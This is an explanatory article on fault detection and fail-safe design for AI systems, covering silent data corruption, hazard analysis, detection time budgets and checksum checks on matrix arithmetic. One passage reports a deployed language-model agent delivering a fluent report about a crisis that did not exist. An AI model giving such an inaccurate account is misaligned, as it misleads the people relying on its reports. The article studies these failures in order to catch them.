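# Self-error detection and fail-safe design in AI systems: consistency checks, anomaly detection and fault injection

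## What faults, errors and safe failure are

Self-error detection means building checks into a computing system that raise an alarm when the system's own results are wrong. Fail-safe design determines how the system responds to an alarm, and engineers test both the checks and the response through fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults. All three belong to the field of dependable computing. A joint committee of two professional bodies, the IEEE Computer Society and IFIP, began to settle the field's vocabulary in 1980. Applying these methods to artificial intelligence takes extra care, because an AI system's wrong results can look like any others. A chip may have miscalculated, a program or data file may contain a mistake, the input may be unlike anything in the training data, or the model may simply be wrong.

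A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of stored numbers, called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The values this produces, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. The last layer produces the network's output, such as a probability for each possible diagnosis.

Training adjusts a network's weights in steps. Each step uses a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working in sync, each handling part of the data or part of the model. Because the chips combine their results at every step, a wrong number from one chip can spread to all the others.

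An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that works on a task over many steps by making tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a program, such as a database search, and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the program and returns the result to the model as text.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault as engineers still use the terms, in work as different as car steering and language-model training. A failure is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cautious wording fits practice, since investigators usually see the error or the failure first and have to work back to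 a cause.

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read mammograms, and the network runs on a chip with one defective multiplier. Such chips do matrix multiplication with a grid of small units. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes one design, in which each unit multiplies an 8-bit activation by an 8-bit weight and adds the product to a 32-bit running total. The fault is that one bit of the defective multiplier's output is stuck at 1. As long as the correct product has a 1 in that position, the fault has no effect and is called dormant. It becomes active with the first product that should have a 0 there, and causes an error, which is a running total that is too high.

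Such defects are hard to find while they are dormant. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues traced missing files in a Facebook database to a single core of one processor (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021). The core correctly gave 142 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 52, but it always gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1 to the power 53. Software that used this power function to compute file sizes therefore treated some files as empty and never wrote them to the database.

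Many errors never cause a failure. In the mammogram chip, the circuitry after the running total may discard the lowest bits and clip the highest ones, which can remove a small excess. Avižienis and colleagues give two more general reasons. The system may contain redundancy, intended or not, and later data may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it.

If the error survives, it leaves the layer as a wrong activation. The next layer multiplies that activation by many weights, which makes many more activations slightly wrong. The network's final estimate of the chance that a growth is malignant might be 20 per cent, where a fault-free chip would have given 70. The failure occurs only when the wrong result leaves the system and the screen shows the doctor "probably benign".

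How much a faulty multiplier reduces accuracy depends on which multiplier it is. Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025), in *Late Breaking Result*, built an accelerator with 64 multipliers in reprogrammable hardware, ran an image classifier on it and forced chosen multipliers to output a constant 0, 1 or −1. Accuracy fell as they disabled more multipliers. When they disabled only one, faults in some positions reduced accuracy more than faults in others, with no clear pattern. An engineer therefore can't predict from the chip's layout how serious a defect will be, at least in this design.

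In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it, so the wrong reading on the screen is now a fault in the hospital's diagnostic process, and the doctor may or may not catch it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experimenters staged the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the percentages do not carry over directly to a clinic, but they are still a good reason not to count the doctor as an independent check.

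### How long faults last

A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on checking processor instructions, lists manufacturing defects, wear from ageing, and design bugs as causes. Design bugs affect most or all chips in a batch, so a second chip of the same model may well produce the same wrong answer. *Migrate Computation, Not Data* (2026) notes that permanent faults also survive a power cycle.

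A transient fault lasts only a very short time. For example, a neutron from cosmic rays can leave a charge in a transistor and flip a bit, but the hardware is undamaged and the same calculation will give the correct result next time.

An intermittent fault comes and goes. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of chip faults in language-model training, gives the example of a partly degraded transistor or wire that delays a signal. The circuit then picks up a wrong value, but only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads, so the chip can pass a bench test and go wrong again in service. In software, an ordinary bug is permanent until someone patches it, while a bug that depends on rare timing behaves like an intermittent fault. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for both hard-to-reproduce bugs and transient physical faults, because the two look alike from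 outside. Chip engineers generally use the narrower sense.

An error can outlast its fault. If a particle flips a bit in a stored weight, the fault is brief, but every later computation that uses the weight gets the wrong value until something reloads it. Training makes this worse. Tyagi and colleagues point out that the computation discards a wrong activation after using it, but a wrong weight gradient changes the model's weights and so affects all later training.

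### Why AI errors are often silent

An error is signalled if it comes with a warning, such as an error message or a failed check, and silent if it doesn't. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on resilient language-model training, lists three outcomes for a hardware error that reaches the software: no effect, silent data corruption, or a crash or hang. Users notice only the crash or hang. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju (2021) observed that most system software relies on processors stopping when they fail, and reported cores whose only symptom was a wrong computation. Such cores are rare, though Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, far above the rate from cosmic rays.

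*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent error. The experimenters aimed a proton beam at a circuit board that was classifying images from a set of ten, in blocks of 100. In one block the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the set contained no bird. The program kept returning answers every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The system log showed no related message, the power readings were in their usual range, and a memory test just before the block had passed. The experimenters found the wrong answers only because they had the correct label for every image, which a classifier in ordinary use does not have.

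Errors can go unnoticed partly because a wrong output often has the same form as a correct one. An image classifier normally returns one of its classes whatever numbers reach its last layer, so a faulty computation can still produce a valid label such as "bird". *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services built on language models, describes faults that drop parts of a conversation or substitute a cheaper model while the server returns its normal success code and passes every health check. For agents, *RITE* (2026) defines a silent tool error as an incorrect intermediate value, as opposed to an explicit failure. For example, a tool might return an out-of-date price in the same format as a current one.

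*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in a language-model agent in live use. In one, the agent delivered a fluent report, on schedule, about a crisis that did not exist. A person reading the output was the best detector of incidents. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they blocked 87 per cent from recurring.

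Errors are also harder to identify when a task has no exact specification. Anyone can check a multiplier's output against arithmetic, but no formula states which mammograms show cancer, which is why developers train a network for the task. Testers call the task of deciding whether an output is right the oracle problem, and its difficulty depends on the fault. Hardware faults have a precise reference even in AI, which is the output a sound chip gives for the same weights and input, apart from small rounding differences. If the network is wrong because of its training, a sound chip will reproduce the wrong answer, so testers have to rely on labelled cases, a second model or human judgement. In a specification fault, as Avižienis and colleagues describe it, the system does what its specification requires and the result is still unacceptable. People may recognise such a failure only by its consequences.

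### Failing safely

Authors define terms for safe failure differently, as *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) shows by comparing definitions in the car industry. The paper's own scheme classifies a system with a given combination of faults by whether it is still in a safe state (one without unreasonable risk), whether it still performs its specified function, and whether it does so at full performance. The table adapts the paper's definitions and adds fail-silent, which the paper omits because it treats silence as just one possible safe condition.

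| Term | What happens after the fault | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Full service continues safely | A driverless car runs its vision network on two computers, either of which can carry the whole load |
| Graceful degradation, or fail-degraded | Service continues safely at reduced performance | A driverless car loses a long-range sensor and drives more slowly |
| Fail-safe | Service ends and the system goes to a defined safe condition | A warehouse robot brakes to a halt when its person detector stops working |
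| Fail-silent | The system gives a correct output or none | A mammogram reader shows no score when an internal check fails, and the doctor reads the scan unaided |

Fail-silent behaviour is close to the opposite of a silent error, because a fail-silent system withholds the wrong answer that a silent error would let through. Some authors call a system "fail-operational" even if it maintains only minimal service, which Stolte and colleagues would class as degraded. Each term holds only for stated faults. The car with two computers is fail-operational if one fails, but may be unsafe if a bug in their shared software affects both.

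Whether a component fails safely depends on what surrounds it. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two motors. If motor A develops a fault and stops applying torque, the steering as a whole is fail-operational provided that motor B can supply the full torque. It is degraded if B can supply less, but still enough to steer safely. If B cannot supply enough to steer safely, switching off motor A leaves the car unsafe.

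The same reasoning applies to stopping a whole machine. A warehouse robot that cuts its drive power and applies its brakes comes to rest on a flat floor, where it blocks an aisle and causes some delay. An aircraft in flight needs working controls to stay in the air and land safely, so its flight computer can't safely shut down on detecting an error unless something else takes over. Flight control has to keep working, fully or in a degraded form, until the aircraft has landed. A driverless car falls between the two. It can pull over, but other road users may have to adapt to it, and Stolte and colleagues note that the car's condition after such a manoeuvre may still exceed the accepted risk.

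### Coverage, false alarms and delay

Fault coverage is the share of faults of a stated kind that a check detects. Avižienis and colleagues express it as the conditional probability that the technique works, given that a fault of that kind has occurred. The figure depends heavily on which faults are counted. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 faults into a chip, and 600 of them never change an output. If a check catches 380 of the other 400 and none of the 600, its coverage is 38 per cent of all the faults, or 95 per cent of those that would have reached a user. Neither figure applies to other kinds of fault, so a check with high coverage of flipped bits may catch no out-of-date prices.

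The false alarm rate is the share of correct cases that the check flags as wrong. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent produces 10,000 false alarms a day if the check runs on ten million correct results. Each alarm may stop a machine, cause a calculation to be repeated or take up someone's time. Engineers can usually lower the rate by making the check less sensitive, but this also reduces coverage.

Detection delay is the time from the first wrong value to the alarm. In the proton-beam experiment of Memon and colleagues, wrong answers continued for about 0.9 seconds until a scheduled reload ended the observation, and none of the ordinary health indicators had shown a problem by then. In data centres the delay can be far longer. Meta runs one set of dedicated hardware tests across all its machines every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that goes bad just after its test could compute wrongly for up to two months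 if nothing else caught it. Meta therefore also runs very short tests alongside normal work, which cover all the machines in days.

The tolerable delay in detecting an error depends on what happens to the wrong value in the meantime. A check on the mammogram reader has to finish before the doctor sees the score. A training run can go back to a copy saved before the error, but it then has to repeat all the work done since.

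## Choosing which faults to catch and how quickly

Every check uses computing time, costs money or raises false alarms, so engineers can't guard against everything. They first list what could go wrong, then decide which faults to check for and how fast each check has to be. In a driverless car, for example, a neural network might search ten camera images a second for obstacles and send brake requests over the car's internal network to a brake controller. Faults can occur in the hardware (a chip miscalculates), the software (an update changes the format of the images), the network (messages arrive late, twice or never) and the data (the training images included no overturned lorries). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds people and organisations to the list, because unclear escalation paths or too much trust in automation can determine whether anyone deals with a technical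 failure.

### Listing failures part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the older of two common methods for listing possible faults. Analysts divide the system into parts and write down what each part should do. For every function, they list the ways it could fail, the effect of each failure and its likely cause. They then score each failure on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the failures with the highest numbers get attention first.

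*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applies FMEA to a collision-avoidance system that warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does nothing. On five-point scales, a software defect in the calculation of brake pressure scored 4 for severity, 3 for probability and 5 for detectability, which were multiplied to give a priority number of 60 out of a possible 125. An attacker posing as a measuring device got the highest severity score, 5, but a priority number of only 15, because the analysts thought it very unlikely. Since a priority number can rank a catastrophic failure low, a team should also look at severity separately.

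Anyone ranking faults should also check which way the detectability scale runs. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) gives high scores to failures that are hard to detect. The scale that Sulaman and colleagues published gives high scores to failures that are easy to detect, which would rank hidden faults lower.

### Listing unsafe actions

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the harm. Following a guide such as the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), they name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and go through the commands one at a time. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the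 car's brake request they are:

- The car sends no request although a pedestrian is in the way.
- It sends one on a clear road, or asks for too little force.
- It sends the right request too late.
- It stops braking too soon.

For each unsafe action, the analysts work out how it could happen and write a requirement to prevent it. A missing brake request might come from a defective chip, a late image or a gap in the training data. It might also come from parts that all work as designed but don't fit together, which is easy to miss when checking each part separately. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that the work is slow and needs experts.

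Sulaman and colleagues had already applied STPA to the same collision-avoidance system. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, but only 13 appeared on both lists. Either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 distinct hazards. The two analyses also rated object-detection failures very differently. In the FMEA, a faulty radar or camera had a moderate severity of 3 and a priority number of 18, because the worksheet listed the effect as the driver getting no warning. In the STPA, a missing, wrong or late detection signal was catastrophic, because the analysts traced its effects through to the collision.

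### Gaps when a part is a learned model

FMEA depends on dividing a system into parts with known functions, such as a brake-pressure calculation. Nobody has specified what each layer of a vision network should do, so engineers tend to enter the whole network as one row on the worksheet, with "misses an obstacle" as the failure and no indication of which obstacles.

STPA can treat the network as a single controller, but analysts still have to explain its unsafe actions. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that when a controller learns by trial and error, its control logic is spread across the network's weights. Checking every combination of situation and action soon becomes impossible, so they divided the task into phases. For a delivery drone, these were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method tests each phase under disturbances,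 such as noisy sensors, a half-blocked field of view, images up to five frames late or winds of up to 40 miles per hour, and records which conditions lead to unsafe actions. These tests can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but they guarantee nothing about untested conditions.

Analysts can also miss faults that arise before the system goes into use. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two covered development as well as operation, although a network's mistakes often originate in its data or training. Qi and colleagues therefore added developers' decisions and the network's internal layers to the analysis. For an emergency-braking controller that learns by trial and error, one unsafe action was writing an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the controller's behaviour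 during training. If the formula leaves out a goal, the controller may give wrong brake commands even when every part works. The extended analysis takes more time and skill, and the evidence that it finds more is the researchers' own rating of the two methods.

Finding hazards doesn't always require looking inside the network. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines only the system around the model, because hazards can arise there whatever happens inside the model. Rismani and colleagues found some of these hazards in a text-to-image product without detailed knowledge of its model. In one of their scenarios, the team that sets the rules for filtering training data delivers them too late for the product team to use. Their FMEA of the same stage didn't include this problem, but showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. Each analysis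 of one stage took 10 to 12 hours.

### Faults that developers have reported

Collections of real faults make a useful checklist for either method. For an early one, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, read 1,059 code changes, issue reports and forum discussions and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They ended up with 375 faults of 92 types, in five classes:

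- model, such as the wrong kind or number of layers
- tensors and inputs, meaning arrays of numbers with the wrong shape or format
- training, the largest class, which includes poor data and badly chosen settings
- use of graphics processors
- misuse of a software library's functions

The interviews revealed faults that were missing from the public written sources. None of those sources concerned a shortage of training data, but interviewees raised it 14 times. In a separate survey of 21 developers, 95 per cent had encountered problems with training data, more than for any other category. One interviewee had loaded data with the channels (an image's colours, for example) in the wrong position, and the program still ran.

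Agents introduce additional faults. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 reports and fixes in 40 open-source projects. They found 34 types in four classes: infrastructure and reliability (155 faults), reasoning and control (86), context and memory (67), and tools and integration (62). These published counts add up to 370, not 385. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0 per cent) and changes in the outside software that a project depends on (21.9 per cent). Forty-seven faults were in how failures were handled, for example in code that suppressed an error and let the agent carry on. A fault list should therefore include faults in the checks and the fallback.

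A team can also try a planned check on old bugs. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) collected 770 bugs from 105 projects, ranging from classical machine learning to agents, and reproduced 652 in *AIFaultBench*. They warn that the mix doesn't show how common each kind of fault is in practice. Such collections also include only faults that someone noticed, so they are a poor guide to silent errors. Fault profiles mined from a company's own incident reports can fill in some of what these collections miss.

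### The time budget

Each fault on the list also needs a deadline. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts three intervals from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. The fault-tolerant time interval runs from the start of a fault to the earliest moment when it could cause a failure if nothing intervenes. The fault detection time interval runs from the start of the fault to its detection, and the fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the system is under control. The detection and reaction intervals together must fit within the fault-tolerant time interval.

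Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle when its perception fails. Detecting the fault takes 0.3 seconds from when it begins, and deciding to brake takes another 0.2 seconds, during which the car covers 10 metres in total. Braking at a steady 5 m/s² takes another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. The car can therefore stop in time only if the fault begins at least 50 metres before the obstacle. Because the car covers 6 metres during detection, the alarm must come at least 44 metres before the obstacle.

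For a speed *v*, a deceleration *a* and a distance *d* to the obstacle, the time available for detection is

(*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v* − decision time.

At 60 metres this leaves 0.8 seconds to detect the fault, and at 50 metres 0.3 seconds. Below 44 metres, even instant detection is too late. At 30 m/s, the same delays and braking take far more room, 15 + 90 = 105 metres.

The figure of 5 m/s² is the minimum braking demand in *UN R152* (2026), a proposal to amend the emergency-braking rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The proposal also calls for a collision warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, if there is time for one. Waiting that long after the decision would add 16 metres, for a total of 66 metres.

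Engineers sometimes slow detection on purpose to avoid false alarms. In the robot described in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026), the monitor detected a frozen AI processor in about 2 milliseconds but took 2,010 milliseconds to report a sensor fault, because the designers had set a 2,000-millisecond threshold to keep brief noise from triggering it. A car at 20 m/s covers 40 metres in that time. Shorter waits matter too. At ten images a second, the rate in the driving example in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023), a check that waits for three bad images in a row can take 0.3 seconds.

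### A fault table for emergency braking

The table gives one fault of each kind for the driverless car, travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. The time allowed is for detection only.

| Fault | Effect | Check | Safe state | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: a multiplier in the vision chip sticks | The network misses a pedestrian and reports no error | Checksums on the matrix arithmetic | Stopped, with a second computer controlling the brakes | 0.3 s |
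| Software: an update puts the colour channels in the wrong order | Detection gets worse on every image | Stored images with known answers, run at start-up | Parked | Until the car moves off |
| Network: camera images arrive late | The network reacts to an old scene | Time stamp and sequence number on each image | Stopped | 0.3 s |
| Data: the training images included no overturned lorries | The network doesn't recognise one lying across the road | Comparison with radar | Stopped | 0.3 s |

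The software fault is present before the journey starts, so the check for it can take minutes. The gap in the training data is also present beforehand, but a start-up test will reveal it only if someone thought to include an overturned lorry, so the car needs a check that works on the road. The UNECE regulation defines a self-check as a function that looks for system failures continuously, at least while the system is active, so a start-up test alone would not meet the definition. The table lists stopping in three rows for simplicity, but the right fallback depends on the traffic and on what still works.

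### Cheap checks and exact checks

A check that needs little computation, such as a limit on how large an activation may be, can catch many kinds of fault, but only if the error is large. An exact check, such as repeating the calculation on another chip, catches much smaller errors but roughly doubles the computation. The deadline often determines which to use. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) cites a limit of 33 milliseconds per image for a driverless car and a running time of 25.5 milliseconds for YOLOv5, an object detector. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds for all fault protection, whereas running the detector twice on one chip would take 51 milliseconds. A separate monitor has more time. The one in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) runs alongside the main perception system and takes about 50 to 100 milliseconds to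 judge whether the objects it reports are plausible, which would fit within a limit of 0.3 seconds.

Another way to save money is to run the exact check on a sample of images. Recomputing every tenth image on a second chip adds only about 10 per cent more computing. At ten images a second, the check takes up to about a second to detect a permanent fault that affects every image, and the car travels 20 metres in that time. The check also has a nine in ten chance of missing a transient fault that spoils a single image. Sampling therefore suits lasting faults that don't need to be caught quickly, but emergency braking needs a check that runs on every image.

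A sensible procedure is to begin with the most severe rows of the table, rule out any check that can't finish in time, and choose the remaining check that catches the fault with the fewest resources. False alarms also count against a check, though not always as much as missed faults. In their STPA, Sulaman and colleagues classed unnecessary braking as a moderate hazard and failure to brake as a catastrophic one.

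A check is a poor choice if the fault it should catch also affects the check. When one chip does a calculation twice, a stuck multiplier can produce the same wrong answer both times, so the comparison passes. A second network trained on the same images will probably also miss the overturned lorry. Time stamps can't reveal old images if faulty software puts new stamps on them. These are common-cause failures, and a team can find many of them by asking, for each row of the table, whether the fault would also disable its check.

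Faults also go undetected when nobody listed their effects, as happened with the new kinds of incident in the eight-week record of a live language-model agent. Checking for the unsafe action itself partly solves this. If radar shows the car closing on a solid object and no brake request has been sent, the car can brake whether the cause is a bad chip, a late image or a gap in the training data. This check also covers causes missing from the table, as long as they don't affect the radar or the brakes too.

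## Checking matrix arithmetic with checksums and recomputation

The fault table for emergency braking lists a checksum on the matrix arithmetic as the check for a stuck multiplier. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation, so checking it covers a large share of the possible hardware errors. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) describes a check that takes much less computation than multiplying twice and comparing the results.

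### The row-sum identity

Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix A, with M rows and K columns, by a matrix B, with K rows and N columns, to get C. Let e be a column of N ones. Multiplying a matrix by e adds up each of its rows, so Ce is the list of row sums of C. The grouping of a matrix product doesn't affect the result, so

Ce = (AB)e = A(Be).

The right-hand side gives the row sums that C should have, without using C. If the two sides differ, there was an error in the multiplication or in the check.

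The full product takes M × K × N multiplications. The check takes K × N additions to find Be, M × K multiplications to find A(Be), and M × N additions to sum the rows of C. If all three dimensions are 4,096, the check takes about 50 million operations and the product takes 69 billion, so the check adds less than 0.1 per cent. Its share of the running time is larger because the chip has to read the matrices from memory again.

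For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The row sums of B are 11 and 15, so A(Be) gives the row sums of C as 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. Similarly, the column sums of A are 4 and 6, so the columns of C should add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. Now suppose a fault changes the 22 to 26.

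| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 26 | 45 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 76 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of row 1 and column 2 are both 4 too high, so the wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 4 restores it to 22. If one row failed its check while every column passed, the error would be in that row's checksum, and the product could be used unchanged.

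Row and column checksums can correct only a single wrong entry. Two errors in different rows and columns leave four possible positions. In *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) put two faults into each of 40 matrix products. The checksums detected all 40 bad products but located only 2 of the 80 faults.

Some combinations of errors pass the check. If four entries at the corners of a rectangle are wrong by +4, −4, −4 and +4, every row and column sum is still right. A single faulty processor could cause this if it computed all four entries, so Huang and Abraham spread the entries over many processors and had a different row of processors add up each row of results. Freivalds' test, a related method, multiplies the entries by random numbers instead of by ones before adding them, so errors that cancel in one test will probably show up in another.

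The identity checks the arithmetic but not the inputs. If a stored weight in B changes before the check begins, both sides use the wrong weight and still agree. After training, when the weights are fixed, an engineer can compute Be once from a good copy of B and store it. A later change to B will then usually make the two sides differ.

### Why the check needs a tolerance

With whole numbers the identity is exact. The mammogram chip described earlier multiplies 8-bit whole numbers, so any mismatch on it means an error.

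Training normally uses floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits, enough for two or three decimal digits. The chip rounds at different points when computing each side of the identity, so the two sides differ slightly even on a chip with no faults. Huang and Abraham knew that rounding could cause false alarms, so they allowed a small tolerance, but they left the analysis to others.

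The classical tolerance comes from a bound on rounding error. The check raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two sides exceeds Ku times the sizes of A and B, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the unit roundoff, which measures the relative error of one rounding. The bound holds only if Ku is at most 0.01. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) calculated Ku for K = 4,096 in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. In the 32-bit format float32, u is about 0.00000012 and Ku is about 0.0005, well within the limit. In bfloat16, u is about 0.0078 and Ku is about 32, so the bound does not apply. When they ran the check in bfloat16, it raised alarms on healthy machines.

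### A test on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues trained a small language model on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they silently produced wrong results. They trained in float32, where the classical tolerance is valid, and added the checksum to every linear layer. The checksum raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the other 14.

They suggest three explanations. First, the errors may have been too rare and too small for the check to distinguish from differences within its tolerance. In an earlier test, about one attention output in 200 was wrong on one machine, but they estimated that even the worst case would change a row sum only about fivefold, which was unlikely to trigger the alarm. Second, the check may have reduced the load on the chips, and some defects show up only under heavy load. Third, the faults may have been outside the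 matrix multiplications.

The last two explanations would mean that the check had little to catch, so the result can't be read as a miss rate of 14 in 15. The first may reflect the tolerance more than the method. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, report that worst-case bounds typically give tolerances 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual rounding differences, so a tighter tolerance might have caught more. Still, the test used real defective hardware, and an engineer relying on this version of the check would have left nearly all of the machines in service.

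### A tolerance fitted to clean runs

An engineer can set a tolerance by measuring how large the differences get on a fault-free chip, instead of deriving it. Khosla (2026) did this in *Calibrating the Checksum*, using 20,000 bfloat16 multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one graphics processor. Khosla divided each of the roughly 80 million row differences by a measure of the size of the numbers involved.

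The target was one false alarm per million products. Each product has 4,096 rows, so the chance of a false alarm on any one row had to be about 1 in 4 billion, too rare to observe directly. Khosla fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 1 per cent of the differences and extrapolated to that probability. A second fit to the largest 0.1 per cent gave a threshold 6 per cent higher. The two thresholds agree well, but both depend on extrapolating far beyond the data.

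Khosla then flipped bits in finished products and counted the alarms.

| Bits flipped | Alarms |
|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 |
| The sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| One of the upper four mantissa bits | 10 of 200 |
| One, two or four of the lowest three mantissa bits | 0 of 600 |

The result for exponent bits, 76 per cent, fell short of the 90 per cent target that Khosla had set before collecting any data.

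The size of the numbers explains most of this pattern. For these matrices, the check flags a row sum that is off by more than about 13, and a typical entry of C has a magnitude of about 21. Flipping an entry's sign changes the row sum by twice the entry, so the check usually catches it unless the entry's magnitude is below about 6 or 7. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the entry, so the error can't be larger than the original entry. A flip in the lowest mantissa bits changes an entry by at most about 3 per cent, which is less than 1 for a typical entry. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that would cause constant false alarms.

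Khosla expected detection to worsen as the sums got longer, but it stayed between 73 and 81 per cent for sign flips as K rose from 512 to 8,192. Two programming details mattered far more. An earlier version of the check added all the row sums into one total before comparing, and it caught none of 1,800 flips in sign and mantissa bits. The analysis code also missed some of the largest errors, because an exponent flip can turn the difference into a special value such as NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than a threshold returns "false", so a check has to test for these values separately.

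The experiment changed only the finished product, not the inputs, the running totals or the program's instructions. Khosla says it does not estimate how often real chips fail. The catch rates may also be too high for faults that occur during the multiplication, because Napolean and colleagues found that flips in a running total often changed the result by only 2 to 9 per cent of a typical entry. The threshold applies to one processor model and one kind of data, so other hardware needs its own calibration.

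### Checking before the result is rounded

Gao and colleagues point out that modern chips take in bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in float32, and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. Much of the rounding error in a bfloat16 matrix product comes from this last step. Checking the result just before it is rounded can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller.

Gao and colleagues also used the mean, largest and smallest values in the matrices to set a separate tolerance for each row. This method gave no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each setting. In bfloat16 tests on mid-sized matrices, it caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, but only 0 to 20 per cent of flips in the lowest exponent bit. On a Huawei Ascend chip, multiplication with the check took 12 per cent longer on average. They report that doing the multiplication twice and comparing the results adds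 more than 200 per cent to the time.

Checking before the last rounding usually means rewriting the multiplication routine, and chip makers' libraries are often closed-source. Napolean and colleagues avoid this by having the library return its result in float32, which they check and then round to 16 bits. Their check, a more elaborate version of the row sums, increased multiplication time by 25 to 225 per cent on an Nvidia H100. The percentage increase was largest for the smallest products, because an H100 multiplies so fast that reading the matrices again can take longer than multiplying them.

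### Recomputing queries and keys

If the chip repeats exactly the same operations in the same order, the original and recomputed results can be compared without a tolerance, because a sound chip produces the same bits both times. Recomputing every step would take too much computation, so it has to be limited to selected steps. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified which steps to recompute in language-model training by injecting faults into each part of the model in turn.

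Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the attention step, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average the values, and adds the result to the numbers that entered the step.

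Xia and colleagues trained two small models, corrupted 100,000 numbers in 1 per cent of the training steps, and tracked the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Faults in the values and in several later calculations caused large jumps in the loss, which faded as training went on. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, but left the largest difference at the end of training. Softmax produces attention weights between 0 and 1 however wrong a query is, so the output looks normal in size. But the model attends to the wrong tokens, and training adjusts its parameters accordingly. Watching for jumps in the loss would therefore miss the faults that do the most lasting damage.

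TrainSDC computes the queries and keys twice. To avoid storing both full sets, it reduces each set to a 128-bit fingerprint by combining the bits of all its numbers. Half of the fingerprint also depends on each number's position, which makes it less likely that two errors cancel. If the fingerprints differ, the system discards the step and repeats it before changing the model's weights.

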